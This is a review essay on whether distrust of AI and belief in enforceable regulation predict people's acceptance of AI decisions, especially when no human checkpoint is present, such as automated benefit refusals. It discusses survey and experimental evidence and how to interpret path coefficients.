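# Trust and Compliance When Human Oversight Is Removed from AI Action

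## The question and the terms it needs

Whether people accept artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on whether they distrust it and partly on whether they believe enforceable rules govern it. Most AI that people have encountered so far has given advice or written drafts and left the final decision to a person. AI systems now also send messages, make purchases and decide applications on their own, and nobody has established whether distrust and doubts about regulation matter more in these cases. Psychologists, lawyers and management researchers have each worked on parts of the problem, often using the same terms with different meanings.

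### One refusal, with and without a signature

Suppose a veteran with lung disease applies for a disability benefit. An AI system searches the file, summarises the record of exposure to toxic chemicals and drafts a refusal. An official who could change the draft reads it and signs it. In a second case, the same system works from the same file and sends the same refusal without an official. The veteran receives the same letter and no benefit in both cases.

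Real agencies work in both ways. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses machine learning to fill in parts of its memos on toxic exposure, which took 30 to 60 minutes each by hand, and according to Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026), the department maintains that the tool makes no decisions about claims. U.S. Medicine's *AI helps VA decrease claims backlogs GAO warns of unintended consequences* reports that a VA official, Robert Orifici, told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Norway's welfare agency, Nav, decides some applications for child benefit, unemployment benefit and pensions with no employee involved, and its system sometimes refuses them. Finland's social insurance institution, Kela, also decides automatically, but only where the facts are beyond dispute, and it rules out decision rules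 based on machine learning. The Nordic systems use simpler technology than the VA's tool but have more power to act.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the signed refusal, the software recommends and the official decides, while in the automatic refusal the software decides, and also executes if it stops a payment. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions rather than only giving advice. As *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students, puts it, when an agent sends an email or modifies a file, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether it got the email right.

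### What the veteran might think of it

Acceptance means willingness to use an AI system or to be subject to its decisions. The veteran cannot choose the system, so in that case acceptance mostly means being content to have the claim settled this way. Researchers measure acceptance as an intention, a choice or a rating, and these measures can give different results.

Trust is the willingness to depend on a person, institution or system because one expects it to perform well and in good faith. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, separate the expectation that a system works reliably from the expectation that it is ethical and sincere. People can hold either without the other. Some philosophers object that software has no good will to trust, so one can only rely on it, as on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people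 treat AI as something they can trust, whatever philosophers conclude. Participants in one study found it natural to say that they trust "the AI" but not that they trust the moon. The veteran has several things to trust, including the software, the official and the department. A signature lets someone who thinks little of the software depend on the official instead.

Distrust is an active expectation of harm, incompetence or bad faith. A veteran who has never thought about the claims software neither trusts nor distrusts it. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures trust and distrust separately in Reddit discussions. In Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, the lead author describes distrust as "active skepticism or concern" that can make people behave more cautiously. A person can also trust and distrust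 the same system. The veteran may rely on the software to find the right medical records and still suspect that the department tuned it to refuse claims.

Legitimacy is the judgement that an actor or practice is proper and entitled to do what it does. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) distinguishes the word's descriptive sense, what citizens regard as rightful, from its prescriptive sense, what they have a duty to obey. Surveys can measure only descriptive legitimacy. Prescriptive legitimacy matters to lawyers. According to Engel, German constitutional law reserves public powers for officials whose appointment traces back to parliament, and exceptions need explicit justification. By that standard, an automatic refusal could be improper even if every applicant were happy with it.

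Regulative legitimacy is the narrower judgement that a system conforms to laws, rules and standards that someone enforces. The veteran could be sure that the software meets every legal requirement and still think that no machine should turn down a sick person.

Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain an action to others and to bear consequences for it. The person who signs off on an action is often accountable for it, but a party can be accountable without signing off. Finnish law specifies who is officially responsible for automated procedures. Job Market Finland, the state employment service, cites those provisions for the automatic statements it issues in unemployment benefit cases, so someone is accountable for each statement even though nobody approves it individually. When a human is present, people seem to hold that human accountable. In the experiment behind *Asymmetric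 Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants judged a human adviser working with an AI assistant. Trust did not shift towards the AI even when it visibly caught and corrected errors, and the researchers infer that participants still held the adviser responsible.

The word "compliance" covers two things. One is doing what a decision or instruction requires. Kela's software, for instance, automatically proposes recovering aid from students whose income exceeded the annual limit, and a student who pays the money back complies. Engel, drawing on the psychologist Tom Tyler, holds that for almost any legal rule, the most important source of this obedience is how people feel the authorities have treated them or someone close to them.

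"Compliance" can also refer to whether a system obeys the law, which is more clearly called "conformity with regulation". South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting behind a social relief grant unconstitutional and invalid, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed. Applicants may well have obeyed that system's refusals for years while the system broke the law. The reverse happens when someone ignores a lawful demand for repayment.

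### Degrees of human involvement

Agencies and companies use the phrase "human oversight" for arrangements that fall anywhere between a person signing every letter and no human involvement at all. These arrangements differ in when a person can act. A human checkpoint is a point at which a person must approve, or can change or stop, an AI system's action before it takes effect.

| Human involvement | In the benefits office | Human checkpoint? |
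|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | An official signs every decision before it goes out | Yes |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Decisions go out unless an official watching the queue stops one | Yes, if the official can act in time |
| Setting goals and reviewing results afterwards | Officials write the rules, then audit samples and hear appeals | No |
| None | The system decides and nobody watches or reviews | No |

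A right of appeal is therefore not a checkpoint. Nav's applicants can ask for an explanation, object and appeal, and these are real protections, but an appeal comes after the refusal has taken effect. Human work earlier in the process is not a checkpoint either. *Automated decision-making*, from Finland's Legal Register Centre, defines an automated decision as one made without human review and approval, even if a human has already assessed the points that needed judgement.

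Some cases do not fit neatly into the table. Kela sends certain students a proposed decision that becomes final unless the student asks for a review. This is a checkpoint of a sort, but it depends on the student, who has the least power of anyone involved. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought technology that uses AI to flag possible problems in food assistance cases. Those cases have a checkpoint if a caseworker must look at them before anything changes, but not if the flag itself holds up the payment.

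A nominal checkpoint exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents an AI system for reviewing scientific literature with mandatory human approval steps, warns that a user who just clicks through such a step provides only the appearance of oversight. The VA may have a milder version of the problem. Its employees told Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, that an automated claims tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits, even though a human decides. Their accounts do not settle how often officials sign without checking, but they do suggest that an official's signature on a refusal gives the veteran less protection than it implies. Because veterans see only the signature, their acceptance of decisions could stay high anyway.

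### The hypothesis

When a person can stop the AI, people's distrust of it and doubts about its regulation only weakly predict whether they accept it, but these attitudes strongly predict acceptance once that person is removed.

The reasoning is that a veteran who expects the software to make mistakes can tolerate it as long as an official is there to catch them, and a veteran who doubts that any regulator is watching can rely on the official to know the rules. Without the official, nothing offsets these doubts when the veteran reads the letter.

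The hypothesis is about how strongly distrust and doubt predict acceptance, which is different from the more familiar claim that people like AI less when no human is involved. In an invented example, applicants rate their acceptance from 1 to 7, and half of them distrust the software. When an official signs, the trusting half averages 6 and the distrustful half 5, a gap of one point. If removing the official lowers the averages to 4 and 3, both groups accept the arrangement less, but the gap is still one point and the hypothesis fails. If the averages become 6 and 3, the gap grows to three points and the hypothesis holds. It would also hold if the averages became 7 and 4, even though overall acceptance would stay at 5.5.

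It could fail in other ways. Removing the official might put applicants off so much that even trusting ones give the lowest rating, and distrust would then predict ratings less well than before. Or the veteran might distrust the whole department, including its officials, and never have been reassured by a signature.

Hardly anyone has tested the hypothesis directly. Harper's doctoral dissertation, *A quantitative study of generative AI advocacy intention determinants*, came close. It used a survey to test a model in which four kinds of legitimacy, including regulative legitimacy, affect trust and distrust, which in turn affect people's willingness to advocate generative AI. The data did not support the proposed paths, but Harper compared low-risk with high-risk uses of AI, not systems with and without a human checkpoint.

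### How to read the evidence

Much of the research on acceptance comes as survey models. Researchers ask people about trust, benefits, worries and use, draw arrows from the supposed causes to the supposed effects, and estimate a number for each arrow, its path coefficient. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a study of 1,343 people who used language models for emotional support, the arrow from trust to use has a raw coefficient of .428 and a standardised one of .348. The raw coefficient means that a person one point higher on the trust scale was, on average, .428 points higher on the use scale, with the other predictors in the model held constant. Scales differ from study to study, so researchers convert points into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread:

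standardised coefficient = raw coefficient × (standard deviation of the predictor ÷ standard deviation of the outcome)

A standardised coefficient of .348 therefore means a person one standard deviation higher in trust was about a third of a standard deviation higher in use. A negative coefficient means the outcome falls as the predictor rises, and a coefficient near zero means the predictor adds almost nothing once the model accounts for the other predictors.

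The conversion can mislead anyone testing the hypothesis. Suppose each extra point of distrust lowers acceptance by half a point whether or not an official signs, and acceptance has a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. If distrust has a standard deviation of 0.6 among people with signed decisions and 1.2 among people with automatic ones, the standardised coefficients are −.20 and −.40. Distrust then appears twice as important in the automatic group, although only its spread differs. Comparisons between the two groups should therefore use the raw coefficients.

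Near-zero values also need careful interpretation. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) surveyed 1,254 students, faculty and administrative staff and found that the clarity of their institution's AI policy had a coefficient of −0.002 in predicting how intensively they used AI. Its model held trust constant, so if clear rules affect use by raising trust, the coefficient excludes that effect. Rules may therefore still matter.

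The causal directions in KPMG's model of trust in AI are also assumptions. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports the model's coefficients as .62 from confidence in AI governance to trust and −.08 from concern about risks to trust. Confidence in regulators may produce trust in AI, but people who already trust AI may also think better of its regulators, or a generally trusting temperament may produce both. We cannot tell which is true from answers collected on a single occasion.

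A randomised vignette can isolate the effect of an official's involvement. Researchers write a short description of a situation, vary one detail, and randomly assign each participant to read one version. If half the participants read about the signed refusal and half about the automatic one, the groups differ on average only in whether an official was involved, so a difference in their ratings must come from that. Comparing real claimants at the VA and Kela would not isolate this effect, because the country, the software and the difficulty of the cases also differ.

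But a vignette only records what people say about a benefit they will never need. Everett and colleagues describe studies in which people said they trusted an AI system and then did not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. *Usable Is Not Enough* reports that participants' trust in unchecked summaries averaged 3.02 out of 5, but does not treat this as evidence that anyone would skip the checking.

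Observed behaviour is still stronger evidence, especially when researchers also randomise the conditions people face. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated cooperation game with a human or a bot and were told, truly or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at eliciting cooperation but lost that advantage once players knew they were playing with bots, an effect that an attitude scale would not have detected.

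Behaviour still needs interpreting. A veteran who never appeals an automatic refusal may accept it, or may be too ill to fill in the form. The hypothesis also faces a problem that better measurement would not solve. Researchers can randomly assign whether an official is involved, but people arrive with their distrust and whatever caused it, such as an earlier claim that the department lost. If distrust predicted acceptance more strongly among people with automatic refusals, the official's absence would explain the stronger link, but the old grievance, rather than the distrust, could be affecting acceptance. To separate the two, an experiment would also have to create the distrust, for example by telling some participants about the software's past mistakes.

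## How distrust lowers acceptance of AI

People who distrust an AI system turn it down because they expect the system or its owner to do harm. People can also turn it down without distrusting it, because they have no use for it or know nothing about it. Researchers disagree about whether distrust is more than a lack of trust, and the answer affects what surveys of AI users can show.

### Distrust and low trust

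In *Trust and distrust*, Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) proposed that trust and distrust can coexist in one relationship. They defined distrust as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct", which covers fear, a readiness to suspect sinister intentions and a wish to protect oneself. The word "confident" separates distrust from a mere lack of trust.

In the rival view, trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale. *Models of Interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) lists several such accounts, including one McAllister himself published in 1995. Nearly two decades after the original proposal, Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) found that research on distrust in organisations still lacked coherence.

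*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two-dimensional view with a chatbot. A newcomer neither trusts nor distrusts it. Someone who has seen it write good poems may trust it with everything, including scientific references, which it gets wrong. Someone who has seen only the bad references may avoid it or double-check its answers. Someone who has seen both lets it write poems but checks every reference.

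On a single scale, the newcomer and the experienced user can get the same score. Suppose that, on scales from 1 to 7, the newcomer scores 2 for both trust and distrust, and the experienced user scores 6 for both. If a researcher reverses the distrust scores, so that 2 becomes 6 and 6 becomes 2, and then averages them with the trust scores, both people get a 4, even though only the experienced user depends on being able to check.

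Online discussions give the two-dimensional view mixed support. Drexel University reports that Pessianzadeh and colleagues analysed more than 230,000 Reddit posts, of which 31% expressed trust, 26% distrust, 41% neither and 1% both. The large "neither" group shows why researchers should not count a lack of trust as distrust. But 1% is a low share if trust and distrust often coexist, although a short post may have room for only one opinion.

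### Measuring the two separately

The questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury designed it for automation in general. Seven of its twelve items express trust and five express distrust. Its designers found correlations of about −.95 between trust and distrust and concluded that they were measuring one thing.

Scharowski and colleagues tested that conclusion with 1,485 US residents. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In one video the AI performed well, and in the other it failed, for instance by stating that 50 is bigger than 5,000 or by apparently not slowing for a pedestrian. The researchers compared a statistical model in which one attitude drives all twelve answers with a model in which two related attitudes do. The two-attitude model fitted the answers better, but not especially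 well. It scored .952 on an index where 1 is perfect and .95 is acceptable, against .887 for the single-attitude model. On another measure, where lower is better, it scored .103 against .157, but the researchers' target was below .06.

The correlation between trust and distrust was −.70. Even this overstates the link, because it pools answers about good and bad AI, and the failures lowered trust while raising distrust. Among answers about AI of the same quality, the correlation is nearer −.5, by a rough calculation from the published effect sizes. Positive emotions also correlated more strongly with trust (.41) than with distrust (−.17). If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the second correlation would be close to −.41.

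The main objection is that the second attitude may be an effect of wording. Some people misread or skim negative statements, whatever the topic, so their answers to those items resemble one another. This habit of answering then appears in the analysis as a separate attitude. Scharowski and colleagues concede that this could explain their result and mention that it has happened with questionnaires about usability and website design. They reply that there are good theoretical reasons to separate distrust from trust. Those reasons justify looking for two attitudes but cannot show that the questionnaire measured two.

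The choice of items also limits what researchers can find. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) began with fourteen items, all about trust, so its analysis could not have produced a distrust factor. Pessianzadeh and colleagues included distrust, but most of their seven distrust dimensions, such as unreliability, incompetence and opaqueness, are the opposites of their trust dimensions.

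### From worry to withdrawal

According to the usual account, people who see a system as risky, opaque or intrusive come to distrust it. They then expect harm, check the system more closely and eventually stop using it. Surveys have tested parts of this sequence.

In *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, Du (2026) surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can work with files, messaging platforms and operating-system commands. Perceived risk predicted distrust with a standardised coefficient of .28, privacy concern with .24 and opacity with .19. Distrust predicted a lower intention to keep using OpenClaw, with a coefficient of −.22. Multiplying the coefficients for risk and distrust gives about −.06, so each worry on its own had only a small effect on intention through distrust. A favourable attitude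 to OpenClaw predicted intention more strongly, with a coefficient of .49. The simple correlation between distrust and intention was also stronger, at −.44, which suggests that much of it reflected how much people liked OpenClaw overall.

The next step, from distrust to expected harm, appears in *Beyond the hype*, a survey of 597 Indonesian bank employees by Yuniawan, Hersugondo and colleagues. The study used protection motivation theory, which psychologists developed in the 1970s to explain health behaviour such as quitting smoking. According to the theory, people decide how to protect themselves by weighing how severe and likely a threat is and how well they could cope with it. Bank employees could protect themselves by avoiding AI.

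Distrust had a direct coefficient of −.276 in predicting the employees' intention to use AI. Its indirect effect, through the bad outcomes they expected, was −.049, or about 15% of the total. This share may be small because of the survey questions rather than a flaw in the theory. The distrust items were mainly about transparency, accountability and data security, while the items on bad outcomes were mainly about work, such as changed responsibilities and fewer jobs, and didn't ask whether employees expected the AI to leak customers' data.

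Neither survey measured whether users check what the AI does. An OpenClaw user who inspects every command and one who lets the agent run freely could both agree that they intend to continue using it. Scharowski and colleagues, following Lewicki's framework, expect distrustful people to either monitor a chatbot closely or avoid it, which are very different outcomes for acceptance. If distrustful people give up on a system only when checking is impossible or too much work, distrust should predict refusal more strongly once a human checkpoint is removed. That pattern would support the hypothesis, but these surveys cannot show whether it occurs.

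### How strong is the effect?

Tam, Kim and Gong (2025), in *Support for Businesses' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 420 Australian consumers, representative of the country by age and gender. They measured trust and distrust separately and included both in one model. Trust had a coefficient of .715 in predicting how beneficial people thought AI products were, while distrust's was only −.084.

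The three surveys measured quite different things under the name of distrust:

| Survey | Example of a distrust item | Trust in the same model? | Could respondents approve the AI's actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | "I feel uneasy about depending on OpenClaw to perform tasks" | No | Not recorded |
| Yuniawan and colleagues | "I don't trust the transparency of AI used in the financial services industry" | No | Not recorded |
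| Tam and colleagues | "Businesses use AI in a deceptive and fraudulent way" | Yes | No |

Du's items measure unease and uncertainty. Three of the four items in the bank survey contain "I don't trust" or "I do not trust", so a high score may only mean low trust. The Australian items come closest to measuring an expectation of bad faith, and that survey had the weakest coefficient. Part of the effect attributed to distrust in the other two studies could therefore come from a lack of trust.

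The Australian figure may also understate the effect of distrust, because it measures the effect on perceived benefits. Someone can believe that companies exploit customers through AI and still find the products convenient. The model had no direct path from distrust to willingness to buy, so distrust's coefficient would not reflect customers who saw the benefits but stayed away out of anger.

The other two surveys are easier to compare, since both predict intention on a five-point scale. Based on the standard deviations in each paper, one extra point of distrust goes with roughly 0.19 points less intention to keep using OpenClaw and 0.35 points less intention to use AI at the bank. The bank employees were also more distrustful, averaging 4.2 compared with 2.9 among OpenClaw users.

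None of the three studies compares distrust with and without a human checkpoint, so they cannot show whether the difference is due to how much control people had. OpenClaw users may have approved some of the agent's actions, but Du did not ask about this or about their reactions to actions they had not approved. The bank survey's questions referred to "the AI system" without specifying whether an employee signs off its output. The Australians approved no AI actions, and their survey did not specify whether a company's staff check the AI. (Tam and colleagues do measure "approval", but they mean agreement that businesses should use AI for purposes such as saving costs.)

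### Seeing the risk and accepting AI anyway

A much larger survey complicates the first step of the sequence, in which awareness of risk leads to distrust. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) draws on 10,294 valid responses from face-to-face interviews across China. Its main analysis covers the 6,617 people who did not answer "do not know" to key questions. They rated how acceptable they found eleven uses of AI, including household robots, autonomous vehicles and virtual companions.

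People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept it (coefficient .055), even after the model accounted for perceived benefits, trust and knowledge of AI. People who were generally inclined to trust automated technology saw both more benefits and more risks. The researchers call this combination "vigilant trust", meaning openness to AI while staying alert to what might go wrong. They suggest that people who engage with AI learn about its dangers as well as its uses, that people think large benefits outweigh the risks, or that people come to see risk as a normal part of progress.

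People who believed that automated systems are well-intentioned saw less risk (coefficient −.198). Believing that the systems are competent made no clear difference in the main analysis. This fits the idea that distrust involves more than noticing danger. A person can think that self-driving cars might crash and still accept them if the manufacturer seems to be trying to prevent crashes.

But the survey had no distrust scale, and the researchers inferred vigilant trust from the pattern of answers. They had included one item about being wary of technology, which they planned to reverse and combine with an item about competence. The two items had a correlation of only .13, so the researchers dropped the wariness item, partly because reversed items often produce noise. But the correlation could also be low if trust and distrust are separate, because a person can find a system competent and still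 be wary of it. A single item isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The result is compatible with Du's survey, in which people who perceived more risk tended to distrust OpenClaw more and have less intention to use it. Du asked about problems with one agent, while the Chinese survey asked about broad concerns such as job losses and privacy. In the Chinese survey, the positive link also disappeared for the application that people had heard of least. Still, companies and governments should not assume that people who can list the dangers of AI are about to reject it.

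### When distrust is justified

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that removing distrust is not always an improvement, although calling it a "barrier" implies that it is. They imagine a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. A customer may reasonably distrust the system even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer profits when it overestimates the risk. Better software would not remove this conflict of interest. Persuading the customer to trust the system would raise acceptance but could leave the customer worse off.

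Distrust can also be a sensible response to poor performance. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people should keep some distrust of AI that does not deserve trust. In the video experiment, average distrust of the chatbot was 2.31 out of 7 when it answered correctly and 4.81 when it got basic facts wrong. If some of those viewers then refused to use the faulty chatbot, their distrust would have kept them from relying on its wrong answers.

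Paaßen and colleagues describe psychological research in which distrustful people were harder to mislead and did better in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail, but were also more likely to disbelieve correct information. For example, a distrustful veteran might notice that a letter refusing a claim doesn't account for a medical record, or might dismiss an accurate explanation of why the claim failed. Whether distrust helps depends on how good the system is and whose interests it serves. None of the three surveys that measured distrust measured either of these factors.

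Paaßen and colleagues also distinguish people who choose to use AI from people on whom others use it. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they call harm that may follow from one's own decision a "risk" and harm that comes from outside a "danger". An OpenClaw user takes a risk and can stop, while a benefit applicant faces a danger and cannot choose another department. An applicant who distrusts the AI may appeal or complain, but surveys of intentions to use AI do not measure either response. The coefficients for OpenClaw users and bank employees may therefore be weak evidence about people who are subject to automated decisions.

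### Does distrust cause the refusal?

All four surveys questioned people only once, so the causal direction is an assumption, as it is in KPMG's model. A bank employee may have decided to avoid AI first and found reasons to distrust it later. A general faith in technology may also affect acceptance. In the Australian survey, people with more of this faith had more trust in businesses that use AI and less distrust of them. If a survey doesn't measure it, some of its effect on acceptance may look like an effect of distrust.

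Another problem is shared-method bias, which can arise when the same people report the supposed cause and effect in the same questionnaire. Someone who is annoyed with AI that day may mark distrust high and intention low, which makes the link look stronger than it is. Someone who tends to agree with every statement marks both high, which makes the link look weaker. Du reports no test for this bias. Yuniawan and colleagues added an unrelated question, found that its answers did not correlate with the others and concluded that the bias was no threat. Their test could detect a general habit of agreeing but not annoyance with AI, which would not affect answers to an unrelated question. *Beyond Risk Reduction* reports that no single factor dominated its answers, which rules out only a very large bias.

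Du's sample contains only people who had used OpenClaw, so it leaves out anyone whose distrust kept them from installing it. The distrustful people who did install it probably had strong reasons, such as hours of tedious work the agent could take over, and those reasons would also make them want to continue. Distrust could therefore look less important among users than it is among people deciding whether to start. The bank survey has a milder form of this problem, since every employee had worked with AI for at least a year, but some may have had no choice. The Australian sample avoids it by including consumers in general.

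Scharowski and colleagues' experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect, because they randomly assigned people to see good or bad AI. It shows that failures create distrust, but not that distrust lowers acceptance, because the researchers did not measure whether anyone would use the systems afterwards. The failures also lowered trust by about as much as they raised distrust, so either change could have caused a later refusal. Telling people about a system's past mistakes would probably also change both. A more precise experiment would keep the system's accuracy constant and vary what people learn about its owner's motives, for example by telling half of them that the department rewards managers for refusing claims.

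## How lawful and regulated status raises acceptance of AI

People sometimes accept a system even though they distrust its owner, because they believe the law limits what the owner can do. A customer who thinks an insurer would like to overcharge may still buy a policy if a regulator checks the premiums. Belief in enforceable rules could therefore raise acceptance of AI even among people who still distrust its owners. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which measure trust in government more often than belief in the rules.

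### Four kinds of legitimacy

The sociologist Mark Suchman's widely used definition of legitimacy, from *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), is a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by a society's norms, values and beliefs. Because the perception is generalised, it can survive individual lapses, so a benefits office does not become illegitimate the first time it wrongly refuses a claim. Suchman distinguished pragmatic legitimacy, where people think the entity serves their interests; moral legitimacy, where they think it does the right thing; and cognitive legitimacy, where they take it for granted.

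Suchman's list has no separate category for law. The sociologist W. Richard Scott provided one in *Institutions and Organizations* (1995), which describes three "pillars" that support institutions. The regulative pillar consists of rules, monitoring and penalties, the normative pillar of values and obligations, and the cultural-cognitive pillar of shared assumptions about how people do things. The last two roughly match Suchman's moral and cognitive kinds, so adding the regulative pillar to his list gives four kinds of legitimacy.

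| Kind of legitimacy | What a veteran might ask about an automatic refusal |
|---|---|
| Regulative | Does the system obey laws that someone enforces? |
| Pragmatic | Does it help people like me get our money? |
| Normative (moral) | Is it right for software to decide this? |
| Cognitive | Is this just how benefits offices work? |

A new law can affect all four answers. If parliament approves automatic decisions, some people may conclude that the decisions are right as well as legal, and after a few years most people may stop noticing them.

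*Initial Trust Formation in New Organizational Relationships* (McKnight, Cummings and Chervany, 1998), a paper on trust between strangers, describes a related idea called "structural assurance". This is the belief that things will probably go well because contracts, regulations, guarantees or similar protections are in place. Someone who buys from an unknown online shop, for example, may rely on the card company's refund policy rather than on the shop. Structural assurance concerns the user's safety, so it differs from regulative legitimacy, which concerns whether the system follows the rules. A benefits system can follow every rule in a country whose rules give applicants little protection, and a company can promise refunds that no law requires.

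### Two routes from rules to acceptance

Rules can raise acceptance by lowering the loss that people expect if something goes wrong. For a benefit applicant, this loss can be written as:

expected loss = *p* × (*L* − *q* × *C*)

An applicant's expected loss is *p*(*L* − *qC*), where *p* is the chance of a wrongful refusal, *L* is what the refusal costs the applicant, *C* is what the applicant recovers if the authorities enforce the rules, and *q* is the chance that they do. In an invented example, one refusal in ten is wrong, a wrongful refusal costs $10,000 and a successful appeal recovers $8,000. An applicant who thinks appeals succeed half the time expects to lose 0.1 × ($10,000 − $4,000), or $600. An applicant who thinks nobody enforces the rules expects to lose $1,000, which is $400 more.

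Now suppose an official catches four in five wrongful refusals before they go out, so that *p* falls to 0.02. The two applicants then expect to lose $120 and $200, so doubt about enforcement adds only $80. This is one way to derive the hypothesis that doubts about regulation matter more when the official is removed. The derivation assumes that applicants believe the official checks. Few people make such calculations, but they may worry less about weak regulation when errors seem rare.

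The other route is trust transfer, in which people extend their trust in a familiar institution to something unfamiliar that belongs to it. An applicant who trusts the welfare agency may trust its new software without knowing the rules that apply to it. Transfer depends on people seeing the connection, so it should be stronger for a chatbot with the agency's name on it than for software that runs in the background. People who think badly of the agency may also think badly of its software.

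### Trust in the government behind the system

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *From institutional trust to AI adoption*, examined both routes in China's public services. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 simulated most of their respondents, including 936 citizens for the main analysis and another 900 for an experiment with different scenarios. The researchers set the strength of the links between attitudes as parameters of the simulation, so its coefficients reflect the theory they built in and cannot confirm it.

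The human evidence comes from a pilot study of 182 graduate students in public administration and related subjects. Each read about a service provided by a human official, a government chatbot or a fully automated system, with low, medium or high stakes. Trust in public institutions predicted trust in the AI service with a standardised coefficient of .357 when perceived risk was held constant, which fits the transfer route. Students who trusted institutions more also saw less risk (−.240), and those who saw less risk trusted the service more (−.513). Multiplying these coefficients gives .123 for the risk route. By this calculation, transfer accounts for about three quarters of the link between trust in institutions and trust in the service. Trust in the service predicted willingness to use it (.650).

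These students may think about government more than most people do. They also answered only one questionnaire, so the causal order is again an assumption. The perceived-risk questions covered worries about privacy and opacity as well as losses that rules could compensate for.

Willingness to use the service was lowest for the fully automated system with high stakes, at 3.41 out of 7, and highest for the chatbot with low stakes, at 5.40. The pilot had only 18 to 21 students per version, too few to show whether trust in institutions mattered more in some versions than in others. In the simulation, it mattered slightly less under full automation. At high stakes, its coefficient in predicting trust in the service was .521, compared with .558 with a human official. Wang and Zhu suggest that automation hides the government's responsibility and so weakens the transfer of trust from government to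 the service. The same pattern in people would count against the hypothesis, but the simulation is only a reason to test for it.

A larger survey of real people found a weaker role for trust in government. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, analysed online responses from 987 people in the UK and 2,157 in Japan, collected in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for AI performing simple and complex tasks in public administration from 1 to 5. Average support for simple tasks was 2.72 in the UK and 3.08 in Japan. For complex tasks, it was 2.23 in the UK and 2.75 in Japan.

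The table shows how many points of support were associated with each extra point of trust in government, which respondents rated from 1 to 7. Both rows control for factors including age, education and political views. The lower row also controls for whether respondents fear AI, think it is beneficial and know how it can help them.

| Model | UK, simple tasks | UK, complex tasks | Japan, simple tasks | Japan, complex tasks |
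|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attitudes to AI | .134 | .096 | .076 | .086 |
| With attitudes to AI | .063 | .040 | .047 | .061 |

In the UK, a person with the highest trust in government would support AI for simple tasks about 0.8 points more than a person with the lowest, or 0.4 points more if both had the same attitudes to AI. The estimate of .040 for complex tasks is too small to distinguish from zero. Trust in government also made no clear difference in either country to who supported AI for both kinds of task, so Pickering and colleagues go beyond their results when they conclude that it consistently predicts acceptance.

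The coefficients may shrink in the lower row because trust in government leads people to see AI as beneficial, which raises support. In that case, the lower row leaves out part of the effect of trust. The coefficients may also shrink because some people view most things favourably, including governments and AI, in which case the upper row overstates the effect. The survey can't separate these explanations.

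The coefficients for trust in government are smaller for complex tasks than for simpler ones in the UK, and slightly larger in Japan, so they do not consistently show that trust matters more when AI does weightier work. They also provide little evidence about human checkpoints, because the questions did not mention whether an official would approve the AI's work.

### Belief in the rules themselves

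A person can trust the government and still think its AI laws are weak. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About 70% believed AI needs regulation, but only 43% believed existing laws and safeguards were adequate. In KPMG's model, confidence in AI governance strongly predicts trust in AI.

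This is the strongest survey evidence that regulated status matters, but confidence in governance may mean faith in the rules or in the organisations that make and follow them. The model does not distinguish between the two, and it predicts trust rather than use.

Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman (2025), in *Lending Legitimacy to Corporate Digital Responsibility*, ran four studies of how customers react to government regulation of AI and to companies' self-regulation. Using survey data from several countries and an experiment with Facebook advertisements, they found that people who worry more about AI more strongly prefer government regulation. Across nine countries, this preference was stronger where regulatory quality was high, but weaker where the rule of law was strong. Perhaps people who can rely on courts to hold companies to their promises see less need for special rules on AI, though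 nine countries are too few to be confident of this.

The researchers also built a customer service chatbot. Participants who worried more about AI were less willing to share data with it, but worry made less difference when the service signalled that it complied with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The signal also made participants feel less vulnerable, as the expected-loss route predicts.

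This is moderation, because a sign of lawful status weakened the influence of worry on what people were willing to do. Under the hypothesis about human checkpoints, an official's involvement would weaken it in the same way. If lawful status and human checks serve the same function, removing the official should matter less to people who believe that a regulator is watching. The chatbot experiment alone cannot show this, because it did not vary whether a human checked anything.

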